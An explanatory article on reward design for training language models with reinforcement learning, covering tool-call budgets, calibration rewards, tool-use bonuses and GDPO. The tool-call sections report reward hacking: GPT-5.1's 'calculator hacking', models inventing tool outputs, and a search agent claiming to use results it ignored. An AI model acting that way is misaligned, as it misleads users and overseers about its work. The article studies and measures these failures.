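The budget is one and a half times the number of reference calls, rounded up. A task with four reference calls has a budget of six, which leaves room for two exploratory calls. If the model makes nine calls on that task, the penalty is −0.25.

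The total reward gives coverage a weight of 0.5 and the penalty a weight of 0.15. For the four-call task, each additional matched step adds 0.125 and each call over budget subtracts 0.0125. Based on these two terms alone, an extra call raises the expected reward if it has more than a 10% chance of matching a missing step. Other terms further discourage extra calls, because they reward the share of calls that are valid and the share that use a tool from the reference list. A separate term compares the argument values.

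The table shows how Qwen3-4B scored on three tool-use benchmarks before training, with the full reward and with parts of it changed.

| Reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Without coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| Without the penalty for extra calls | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| With a budget equal to the reference calls | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

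A strict budget did worse than no penalty on two of the benchmarks, which suggests that some of the extra calls were useful. During training, the penalty shrank towards zero in three of the four models, so those three learned to stay closer to the budget.

The effect on accuracy is less certain. When Abdelaziz and colleagues generated the training data with a different model, Qwen3-4B's score on BFCL Multi-Turn fell from 29.0 to 22.6. They describe that experiment's results as within noise. By that standard, the differences of 4.0 and 6.6 points in the table could also be noise.

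### Rewards for abstaining

Some tasks in Abdelaziz and colleagues' training data have no suitable tool. On these, the model gets a reward of 1 if it makes no calls and 0 if it makes any. This rule is simple because the developers know in advance that the model should abstain. For most questions, whether the model should abstain depends on how likely it is to answer correctly.

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else always favours guessing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. The factual-question reward in *When the Judge Gets Played* also favoured guessing, because declining to answer scored 0, the same as a wrong answer. The project was meant to teach models when to abstain, so some runs used a separate abstention reward for 10% or 20% of the training data.

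A developer can give a fixed reward for abstaining, such as 0.3, when a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. Guessing then has the higher expected reward only if the answer has more than a 30% chance of being right. This also discourages the model from trying questions it could learn to solve. If the model is right 20% of the time on a question, abstaining has the higher expected reward, and once the model always abstains, it has no correct answers to learn from.

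### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from MIT, trains models this way with a method called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). After reasoning, the model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is

*reward* = *correct* − (*confidence* − *correct*)²

where *correct* is 1 or 0. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from what happened. A correct answer given with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence gets −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0.

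The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning the model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is *p*, stating it gives an expected reward of *p*². The table compares this with always claiming certainty.

| Chance of being right | Reward for a correct answer alone | RLCR, confidence of 1 | RLCR, confidence equal to the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
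| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

RLCR still lets the model guess, since even a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns slightly more than nothing. But it rewards the model for reporting low confidence when it guesses, so a user or program can ignore those answers. The model also still earns more by improving its answers, because *p*² rises with *p*.

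This last property depends on the scoring rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that logarithmic loss, another proper scoring rule, could lead a model to give wrong answers on purpose. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0. The guide attributes the Brier score's resistance to its limited range, but the weight of the Brier term matters too. If it were tripled, a deliberately wrong answer would again earn more than an honest one whenever the chance of being right was below two thirds.

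In the MIT experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made models' confidence less accurate, while RLCR made it substantially more accurate. RLCR maintained answer accuracy on a range of datasets, including some unlike the training data. It also did better than separate classifiers trained afterwards to estimate confidence.

RLCR also provides a useful training signal when every answer in a group is wrong. The reward is then minus the squared confidence, so GRPO favours the rollout with the lowest confidence. A tag bonus would instead reinforce the use of tags, which is unrelated to the failure.

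### When partial credit helped

Partial credit helped most clearly on problems that a model could not solve at all. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) created puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about building machines that sort robots by coloured patterns. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B never wrote a program that passed every test, even with 128 attempts per puzzle.

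Sun and colleagues tried three ways of training it:

- With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learned nothing, because it never succeeded.
- With the share of tests passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled. Fewer than 0.01% of its programs passed every test.
- With about 100 steps of partial credit followed by the all-or-nothing reward, it eventually learned to solve the whole family.

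After the switch, the success rate stayed below 1% for around 450 steps, then rose suddenly. By the end, the model could solve every test puzzle when given enough attempts. The warm-up only had to make success possible, because each training step had 768 rollouts, and even a 0.5% success rate would give the all-or-nothing reward about four successful programs per step to reinforce.

Li and colleagues' two-stage training followed the same plan and had no clear benefit. But their models could already solve many of the problems, so the all-or-nothing reward had successes to reinforce from the start. Also, unlike a mixed set of programming problems, Sun and colleagues' puzzles all came from one family and shared a strategy, so a model that discovered the strategy on one puzzle could use it to solve the rest.

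## Rewards and penalties for tool calls, from search agents to GPT-5.1

A model can call a tool without using it for its intended purpose. For example, GPT-5.1, which OpenAI deployed in ChatGPT in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and classify it as a new form of reward hacking. Their paper doesn't describe the reward behind it. A reward for opening the browser, whatever the model did there, would be enough to explain the behaviour, because the model would get the same reward for a calculation as for a search.

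Calculator hacking continued after GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used a GPT-5 model to check samples of real ChatGPT conversations, including the chain of thought, and found calculator hacking in 11.0 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 and 35.2 with GPT-5.4. Between the same two models, cases in which the model misstated or invented a tool's output rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000 turns. These rates exclude business customers, API users and conversations with attached files. Part of the increase may also come from changes in what users asked or in OpenAI's standing instructions to the model.

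Williams and colleagues say OpenAI could have caught calculator hacking before it released GPT-5.1. They take conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They then run an automated audit to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. When they applied this retrospectively to GPT-5.1, the audit found calculator hacking.

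Its frequency was harder to predict. The forecast for GPT-5.4, 1.7 per 100,000 turns, was 21 times too low, the largest error among 20 categories. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between their simulation and the real product. The forecast for misstated or invented tool results was close, at 198.2 per 100,000 turns, so a simulation can capture some misuse of tools.

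### Why developers reward tool use

Developers reward tool calls because a model whose first calls fail may stop making them. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, describes this happening to Qwen2.5-32B with a code interpreter. The model's programs often failed because of simple mistakes: a missing import, an undefined variable, wrong indentation or a result that was never printed. Without a reward for tool calls, the number of calls dropped quickly, and the model went back to reasoning in text.

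An outcome reward reinforces whichever method currently works best. If a model solves 30% of problems in text but only 10% with code, training favours text, even if code would work better after some practice.

A constant reward for tool calls kept the model coding but caused a different problem. The calls multiplied until the model ran out of room to submit an answer, and accuracy fell. The team therefore made the reward fade:

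*reward* = *outcome* + μ × *tool-call reward* + *format*

The weight μ shrinks during training, so the model first learns to use the interpreter and later learns mainly to answer correctly. Sun and colleagues' warm-up with partial credit follows the same plan. The complete method beat the team's own strong baseline by up to 6.1 points on AIME 2025, but it also replays past successes, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of the shrinking reward.

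Fading out the tool-call reward works less smoothly with ordinary GRPO. When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out μ, so the tool-call reward keeps its full effect until μ reaches zero. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* avoids this problem for replayed rollouts by dropping the division.

### Paying only when the answer is correct

A developer can also withhold the bonus from wrong answers, so that a model can't earn it by calling tools and neglecting the question. DeepEyes, a model that can zoom in on parts of an image, had a reward of this kind:

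*reward* = *correct* + λ × *correct* × *used tool*

*Correct* and *used tool* are each 1 or 0, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus doesn't depend on the number of calls or on whether they helped.

In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) tested this bonus on Mini-o3, another model that could already zoom. They trained it on 1,200 questions about the positions of objects in photographs, such as which of two things a man is facing. At the start of training, the model used zoom in about 20% of its rollouts. The table shows how often it zoomed by the end and its accuracy on two spatial reasoning benchmarks. Some runs included an entropy term in the training objective to keep the model's choice of tokens varied.

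| Training | Rollouts with a tool call at the end | 3DSRBench | CV-Bench-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.5 | 77.6 |
| Correctness alone | about 2% | 59.2 | 76.7 |
| With the tool bonus | 100% | 59.9 | 74.5 |
| Correctness alone, tool banned | 0% | 58.1 | – |
| With the entropy term | about 3% | 62.9 | 78.8 |
| With the entropy term, tool banned | 0% | 57.8 | – |

The bonus raised tool use to 100% of rollouts. Accuracy was 0.7 points higher on 3DSRBench than without the bonus, and 2.2 points lower on CV-Bench-3D. Both differences are small enough to be partly chance, but they don't suggest that zooming five times as much made the model much better.

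Normalising rewards within a group helps explain the rise. Suppose ten rollouts are all correct and two of them used the tool. If only correctness is rewarded, all ten advantages are zero, and the algorithm in these experiments would discard the group. With the bonus, the two that zoomed get an advantage of 2.0 and the other eight get −0.5, however small λ is. The pressure to zoom is therefore strongest on questions the model already answers reliably.

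The additional zooming also revealed little new. Kim and colleagues sampled 50 rollouts per question from each model partway through training and compared the regions they had enlarged. The model with the bonus zoomed about three times as often per question as the one without it, but its regions overlapped about as much (0.557 versus 0.554, on a scale from 0 to 1). With the entropy term, the overlap fell to 0.494. In one example, the question is whether a man is facing a dressing room or a baby. The model trained on correctness alone kept enlarging the man's upper body, while the one with the entropy term also looked at the stroller.

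Kim and colleagues describe tools as scaffolding that helps a model learn even if it later stops using them. The strongest evidence is that the entropy term helped only when the model could zoom. The model reached 62.9% with the zoom tool and 57.8% without it, even though it hardly used the tool by the end of training. The 62.9% is the best score during training on the same benchmark, so it somewhat overstates the model's performance, but the model with the tool also did best on CV-Bench-3D.

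They also tried a bonus from Pixel Reasoner, another image model, that stops once the tool is in regular use:

*reward* = *correct* + α × max(*target rate* − *current rate*, 0) × *used tool* + β × min(*allowed calls* − *calls*, 0)

The current rate is the share of rollouts for that question that use the tool. If the target is 30% and the current rate is 20%, each rollout with a call receives a bonus of 0.1 × α. The bonus disappears at 30%. The last term penalises any rollout with too many calls. Unlike the DeepEyes bonus, this one also applies when the answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues report the same trend as with the simpler bonus.

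The same pattern appeared on questions about medical images, with a different model and a larger set of tools that included text recognition and object detection. The model scored 46.3% when rewarded only for correctness, 47.2% with a tool bonus and 48.8% with the entropy term. With the bonus, it used tools almost all the time.

### Helpful calls and harmful calls

Overall accuracy can hide the fact that tool calls correct some answers and spoil others. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured these effects separately by testing each model with and without a zoom tool. A call is helpful if the model gets the question wrong without the tool and right after calling it, and harmful if the reverse happens.

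They trained two models on about 15,000 questions, mostly about high-resolution images. They compared a reward for correctness alone with one that added 0.1 when a correct answer included a tool call. Qwen2.5-VL, which had no earlier training with this tool, called it much more often with the bonus, and both helpful and harmful calls increased. Its calls became only modestly better at correcting failures. The bonus changed little for Qwen3-VL, which had learned to use the tool before its release.

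With a bonus of this size, tool calls can increase a model's reward even when they lower its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without the tool. If it calls the tool on every question, and the calls correct 20% of its wrong answers but spoil 15% of its right ones, its accuracy falls to 59%.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Average reward without the bonus | Average reward with the bonus |
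|---|---|---|---|
| Never call | 60% | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Always call | 59% | 0.590 | 0.649 |

With the bonus, the less accurate strategy earns a higher reward. Of the correct answers that earn the bonus, 86% are to questions the model could have answered without the tool. The best strategy would be to call the tool only on questions the model would otherwise get wrong, which would give an accuracy of 68%, but the bonus is the same whether or not the model needed the tool.

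Even without a bonus, most of the improvement from this kind of training had little to do with the tool. Ma, Zhang and colleagues attribute about 30% of the total change in Qwen2.5-VL's performance to the tool, and 22% in Qwen3-VL's. They also trained both models without the tool. When tested without it, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after training without the tool and 63.6% after training with it, while Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%. These results don't show the scaffolding effect that Kim and colleagues describe, perhaps because finding a small detail in a large image takes different skills from judging where objects are.

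Two of the researchers examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL could not answer before or after training. In 82 of 100 cases where the model did not call the tool, it should have. In 99 cases where it did, it enlarged the wrong region 52 times. In 37 of the 47 cases where it enlarged the right region, the enlarged image contained the answer, but the model still got it wrong. A bonus for tool calls could help with the missing calls, but it doesn't directly reward choosing a better region or reading it more carefully. Ma, Zhang and colleagues suggest rewarding calls that correct a failure and discouraging those that turn a right answer into a wrong one.

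### Searches whose results the model ignores

Search agents are especially prone to empty calls. A program crash is visible, but a model can run a search, ignore the results and answer from memory without anything looking wrong. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this "tool-call hacking" in *Proof-of-Use*. They argue that the usual format and answer rewards allow it because neither depends on whether the model used what it found.

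They demonstrate it with DeepResearcher, an agent trained with those two rewards to search the web. When they replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content", the agent wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next step. The paper gives one example and describes the behaviour as consistent.

Another sign was that the agent came to use one tool for almost all its calls. After training with a larger set of tools, 94.6% of its calls were web searches and only 3.2% opened a page to read it. This is weaker evidence, because an agent could rely on one tool and still read the results.

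Their remedy makes the model account for every result. Each result has an identifier, and after each call the model must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the ones it will use. The reward for a response in a valid format is

*reward* = (*citation* + *sensitivity* + *answer*) / 3

and a response in an invalid format gets −1.

Each step scores 1 if its statement is well formed and consistent and −1 otherwise, and the citation score is the average over the steps in the response. A response with no tool calls gets 0.

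The sensitivity score tests whether the model's rating of the evidence depends on what the evidence says. If the model rated the results helpful, the training program replaces the cited text with unrelated text, and the score is the drop in the model's probability of outputting "helpful". A drop from 0.9 to 0.2, for example, gives a score of 0.7. If the model rated the results unhelpful, the program inserts a plausible passage, and the score is the increase in the probability of "helpful". In the main experiments, the program does this at one step per response.

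The answer score combines other models' judgements of whether the cited evidence supports the answer and whether the answer is correct. Support has more weight early in training, and the weight shifts to correctness as the model improves.

The citation score works as a tool bonus that doesn't require a correct answer. Suppose support and correctness count equally and the sensitivity score is 0. A correct answer from memory then earns 0.5/3, or 0.17. A wrong answer earns 0.33 if the model searches and correctly labels every result as unhelpful, even if it gets nothing for support. The bonus is therefore large enough to rank a wrong answer above a right one, though some preference for searching is reasonable in an agent meant to base its answers on sources. Ma, Huang and colleagues don't report a model exploiting the bonus.

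The table gives averages over the seven question-answering benchmarks. One column shows accuracy as judged by a language model, and the other shows F1, which measures word overlap. R1-Searcher, which learns to search in two stages of reinforcement learning, is a baseline.

| Model | Judged correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher | 55.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepResearcher, web tools only | 61.8 | 53.9 |
| DeepResearcher, all tools | 60.2 | 52.6 |
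| Proof-of-Use, imitation only | 41.9 | 35.5 |
| Proof-of-Use | 67.4 | 57.2 |

DeepResearcher did slightly worse with more tools. With the same full set, Proof-of-Use beat it by 7.2 points on the judge's scores and 4.6 on F1. The judge's scores may favour Proof-of-Use, because its training also rewarded answers that a judge accepted.

Proof-of-Use also first trained its model to imitate solutions written by GPT-5. Imitation alone gave poor results, so the reinforcement learning clearly mattered, but the imitation training may have contributed to the final lead.

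Adding a tool that was useless for the task also lowered the agent's score less than DeepResearcher's. When Ma, Huang and colleagues added one for a set of biomedical questions, DeepResearcher's score fell from 38.9 to 31.8 and Proof-of-Use's from 45.6 to 43.9. On a second set, DeepResearcher's score fell by 4.5 points and Proof-of-Use's by 0.4.

When the score for supported answers was left out of the reward, training was unstable and often collapsed. Checking sensitivity at two steps instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result. However, this check measures only how the model rates the evidence, so a model could learn to recognise useful results and still answer from memory.

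### Charging for calls

Several methods take the opposite approach and penalise excessive calls to save computing time, including the one in *Acting Less Is Reasoning More* (2025). The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each call, like a length penalty that counts calls instead of tokens. It has the same weakness under GRPO, because when every answer in a group is wrong, even a tiny penalty favours the rollouts with the fewest searches. Training then discourages searching on questions that the model can't answer from memory.

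Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, charge only for calls that a judge considers unnecessary:

*reward* = *correct* − 0.5 × *unnecessary calls*

The judge is GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model. It receives the question, the tool and the input to the tool. It labels a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer the question without that tool.

They designed the penalty to discourage a kind of false association that a reward for correct answers doesn't prevent. Their training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from Python. In each run they added one of three irrelevant cues to all the factual questions: a label suggesting that the question came from a web index, the word "reference" in brackets, or an instruction to put the answer in tags. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 30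 steps with a reward for correct answers alone.

The model learned to search in response to the cue. On grade-school mathematics problems, it searched 40.1% of the time with the web-index label and 0.9% of the time without it. The table shows how much each cue increased searches, and the accuracy on problems with the cue. DeepMath is a set of harder problems.

| Problems | Cue | Increase in searches, no penalty | With the penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | With the penalty |
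|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Web-index label | 39.2 | 0.0 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| GSM8K | "Reference" | 20.1 | 0.1 | 86.4 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | Answer tags | 9.5 | 0.3 | 81.6 | 91.8 |
| DeepMath | Web-index label | 19.9 | 0.0 | 53.4 | 55.2 |
| DeepMath | "Reference" | 7.7 | 0.2 | 56.4 | 58.6 |
| DeepMath | Answer tags | 21.7 | 0.0 | 48.8 | 55.2 |

The penalty eliminated nearly all of these searches, and accuracy rose in every row. In five of the six rows, accuracy was also higher than for a model trained with neither the cue nor the penalty. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the fall in searches is too large and consistent to be chance.

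The needless searches sometimes had little effect on accuracy. The model trained with the web-index label scored 83.0% on grade-school problems that carried the label and 84.4% on the same problems without it, although it searched far more often when the label was present. When searching changes accuracy so little, a reward for correct answers barely discourages it.

The false association formed only with a tool the model was learning to use well. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on the harder mathematics problems stayed below 50%. When Yang and colleagues put code-like cues on the mathematics problems instead, the model didn't use Python much more on factual questions. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since code-like cues on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points.

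The cue also had to be a fairly reliable sign of a factual question. With the answer-tag cue, needless searches on DeepMath rose by about 12 points when 80% of the training questions with the cue were factual, but did not rise when 70% were. Real training data seldom has a cue as reliable as the ones in the main experiment, though a standard template for one type of question could come close.

The results don't show whether the penalty also suppresses useful searches. Yang and colleagues report its effect only on mathematics problems, where the right number of searches is close to zero, so a model that stopped searching altogether would do just as well on this measure. The risk depends on how often the judge is wrong. If one search raises the chance of a correct answer from 25% to 55%, it is worth making unless the judge rejects it more than 60% of the time. If the same improvement takes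 three searches, the limit for each falls to 20%. The judge may well make such mistakes, because a model with 7 billion parameters may not be able to produce a fact that a competent model could produce without searching.

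## Combining several rewards: NVIDIA's tests of weighting, gating and separate normalisation

Most developers who use several rewards add them up and give GRPO the total. In January 2026, researchers at NVIDIA argued in *GDPO* that this loses information. Suppose a group has two rollouts, and each rollout can earn two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one rollout earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in either case, so it reinforces a rollout that earns both rewards no more than a rollout that earns one.

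NVIDIA's alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), standardises each reward separately within the group. It then adds the results, with a weight for each:

*advantage* = *w*₁ × *standardised reward 1* + *w*₂ × *standardised reward 2*

With both weights at 1, totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41, while 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and 0.71. A last step standardises the advantages over the whole batch, so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, some of NVIDIA's runs failed to converge. *C-MORAL* (2026), which uses GDPO to train a model that modifies molecules, also found the step important for stability.

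NVIDIA counts how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce, and GDPO produces more than GRPO. GDPO doesn't always improve on GRPO, though. In one of the paper's examples, three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives no signal. The second reward is the exact opposite of the first, so the two standardised rewards cancel when GDPO adds them with equal weights. GDPO's advantages are therefore also zero, although the paper says they would be non-zero.

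### The tag bonus under GDPO

The table applies GDPO to the two groups of four rollouts from the opening example, where the rewards are for a correct answer and for the right tags. The figures are from before the batch step.

| Group | Rollout | Equal weights | Tag weight of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | correct, tagged | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| Mixed | correct, untagged | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Mixed | wrong, tagged | 0.00 | −0.90 |
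| Mixed | wrong, untagged | −2.00 | −1.10 |
| All wrong | wrong, tagged | 1.73 | 0.17 |
| All wrong | wrong, untagged (three of these) | −0.58 | −0.06 |

With equal weights, a correct untagged answer ties with a wrong tagged one, as it does under GRPO with a tag bonus of 1. Giving the tag reward a weight of 0.1 ranks the correct answer higher, but only if the weight is applied after standardisation. Multiplying the raw tag reward by 0.1 beforehand would change nothing, because dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the factor.

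The weight also has an effect in the all-wrong group, which it doesn't under GRPO. The tagged wrong answer's advantage falls from 1.73 to 0.17, or to 0.24 after the batch step if these eight rollouts are the whole batch. Mistral's older, simpler method, which divides by the standard deviation of a whole minibatch, gives 0.21, so separate normalisation is no better for this problem.

It also leaves another problem unsolved. In the earlier group of 16, with 14 correct tagged answers, one correct untagged and one wrong tagged, the correct untagged answer still gets −0.13, the same as under GRPO. Because it is the only rollout without tags, its standardised format score is −3.87, and even a tenth of that outweighs the 0.26 it gets for being correct.

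### Tool calling, mathematics and code

NVIDIA first compared the methods on tool calling, training two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per question. The format reward was 0 or 1. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, argument names and argument values matched a reference. The table gives average results from five training runs on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

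| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO without the division | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

GDPO did better on both measures. Some of the gain may come from weighting. When GRPO adds the rewards, one with a range of 6 tends to dominate one with a range of 1, whereas GDPO puts both on the same scale. NVIDIA reports no GRPO run with a larger format weight, which would have tested this. The third row shows a risk of Dr. GRPO's remedy, which is to skip the division by the standard deviation. The model learned to call tools about as well but never learned the format.

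In the mathematics tests, a response earned 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Training ran for 500 steps with DLER's recipe. The table gives accuracy on AIME, the share of AIME responses over the limit, and average accuracy on five benchmarks including AIME.

| Model | Training | AIME (%) | Over the limit (%) | Five benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | 29.8 | 91.5 | 51.7 |
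| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | 23.1 | 10.8 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GDPO | 29.4 | 6.5 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 55.4 | 85.6 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GDPO | 53.1 | 0.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.7 | 71.3 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GRPO | 54.6 | 2.5 | 70.6 |
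| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GDPO | 56.9 | 0.1 | 70.9 |

GDPO beat GRPO on AIME with all three models, and its responses exceeded the length limit less often. But all three models scored lower on AIME than before training. The large gain in average accuracy occurred only with the smallest model, whose GRPO run started losing accuracy after about 400 steps. No run used the correctness reward alone, so the length reward's effect on accuracy is unknown.

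For programming, NVIDIA trained the 7B model with a reward for the share of tests passed and a length reward that only fully correct programs could earn. Averaged over four benchmarks, GDPO's programs passed 63.4% of tests and GRPO's passed 60.9%, with about the same share of responses over the length limit. When NVIDIA added a third reward for programs that run without errors, the two methods passed about the same share of tests (62.0% and 61.9%), but GDPO produced fewer programs with errors (12.8% compared with 14.2%) and fewer overlong responses (12.1% compared with 15.5%).

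### Lower weights and a gate

In the mathematics runs, the model reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped. To put accuracy first, NVIDIA tried either lowering the weight of the length reward or gating it, which here meant giving the reward only when the answer was correct. The table gives the 7B model's average accuracy on the five benchmarks and the percentage of responses over the length limit.

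| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68.3 / 0.9 | 68.8 / 0.2 | 68.3 / 10.7 | 70.4 / 4.9 |
| 0.75 | 67.8 / 1.0 | 68.7 / 0.5 | 70.0 / 14.6 | 70.4 / 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 68.7 / 0.9 | 68.6 / 0.5 | 70.4 / 17.1 | 70.8 / 12.3 |
| 0.25 | 68.8 / 2.1 | 69.3 / 1.6 | 70.6 / 20.2 | 71.2 / 13.8 |

Without the gate, halving the weight had almost no effect on either measure. NVIDIA concludes that an easy reward can dominate a hard one despite a lower weight. If little opposes the shortening, a lower weight may only slow it. The lowest weight tested was 0.25, though, so the experiment provides no evidence about weights of 0.1 or less, which are common for format rewards.

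With the gate, accuracy rose in seven of the eight comparisons, and lowering the weight now led more responses to run over the limit. NVIDIA's claim that GRPO failed to turn the looser limit into better accuracy is true only at a weight of 1. At the lower weights, gated GRPO came within 0.6 points of gated GDPO. The gate therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, while separate normalisation mainly keeps more responses within the limit. The paper mentions repeated training runs only for tool calling, so differences of half a point here could be due to chance.

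The gate matters even more under GDPO, as this example shows. Suppose eight of 16 answers are correct and one of those eight is over the limit. The table gives the advantages when both weights are 1, before GDPO's batch step.

| Answer | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, within the limit (seven) | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Correct, over the limit (one) | −0.88 | −2.87 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
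| Wrong, within the limit (eight) | −0.88 | −0.74 | −0.97 | −1.88 |

Without the gate, GRPO scores the long correct answer like a wrong one. GDPO scores it far lower than a wrong one, because exceeding the limit is rare in this group and standardising magnifies rare failures. This may be why GDPO's models kept to the limit so closely. With the gate, both methods rank the long correct answer above the wrong ones.

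A gate doesn't always keep long correct answers from getting a negative advantage. If short correct answers get a reward of 1 + *w* and long ones get 1, a long correct answer falls below the group mean once the share of short correct answers exceeds 1/(1 + *w*), assuming the rest are wrong. That threshold is half the group when the weight *w* is 1, two thirds when it is 0.5, and 80% when it is 0.25. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) found that a length reward had begun to penalise long correct solutions at two thirds, and fixed this with a one-line clamp.

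### Comparisons by other researchers

Other groups have found smaller and less consistent gains from GDPO. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained four Qwen coding models with seven rewards, including ones for valid syntax, passing every test and running quickly. At 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, GDPO and GRPO differed by at most 0.2 points in average accuracy over four benchmarks. At 7 billion, GDPO averaged 48.9% and GRPO 47.3%.

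Their own method beats both at every size, with a lead of 0.8 to 4.2 points over GRPO. Like GRPO, it sums the rewards, but it uses the correlations between them to set the divisor, so that a reward with a large range can't dominate the scale. In the all-wrong group, only the tag reward varies, so the divisor is 1 and the tagged wrong answer gets 0.075, compared with 0.39 for the best rollout in the mixed group.

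*When Rewards Disagree* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on questions about videos, using rewards for format, accuracy and length. For each method, the table shows the average of nine accuracy measures and the average response length on four benchmarks, from three training runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, equal weights | 51.2 | 3,150 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.1 | 2,940 |
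| Fixed weights, with accuracy counted double | 54.2 | 3,141 |
| One length weight, adjusted during training | 52.5 | 2,516 |
| Weights chosen for each group | 54.4 | 2,521 |

GDPO was slightly more accurate than GRPO and used fewer tokens, but doubling the weight of the accuracy reward helped about three times as much. Weighting can evidently work when no reward is as easy to satisfy as NVIDIA's token limit. The comparison did not include GDPO with the doubled accuracy weight.

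Researchers at Apple did find GDPO better than GRPO. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) used GDPO to train image-captioning models with separate scores for correctness, completeness and language. These scores often conflict, because a longer caption covers more but also risks more errors.

*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training agents that act as caregivers, points out a limitation of any weighted sum of rewards. GDPO treats safety as one of five rewards, so a rollout with a safety violation can still get a positive advantage if it scores well on the other four. A requirement that must hold however well a rollout scores on other rewards therefore needs a gate or a veto.

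### Adding, multiplying and gating

The table shows what different rules pay when a task score between 0 and 1 comes with a reward for tags.

| Rule | Wrong, tagged | Half right, tagged | Correct, untagged | Correct, tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 for tags | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Add 0.1 for tags if fully correct | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Multiply by 0 if untagged | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
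| Multiply by 0.9 if untagged | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Only adding the rewards together gives a wrong answer any reward. But if missing tags multiply the reward by 0, a correct answer without tags gets no more than a wrong one. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which scores the steps of a solution, avoids this by keeping each penalty factor above 0, so no single type of bad step can reduce the whole reward to 0.

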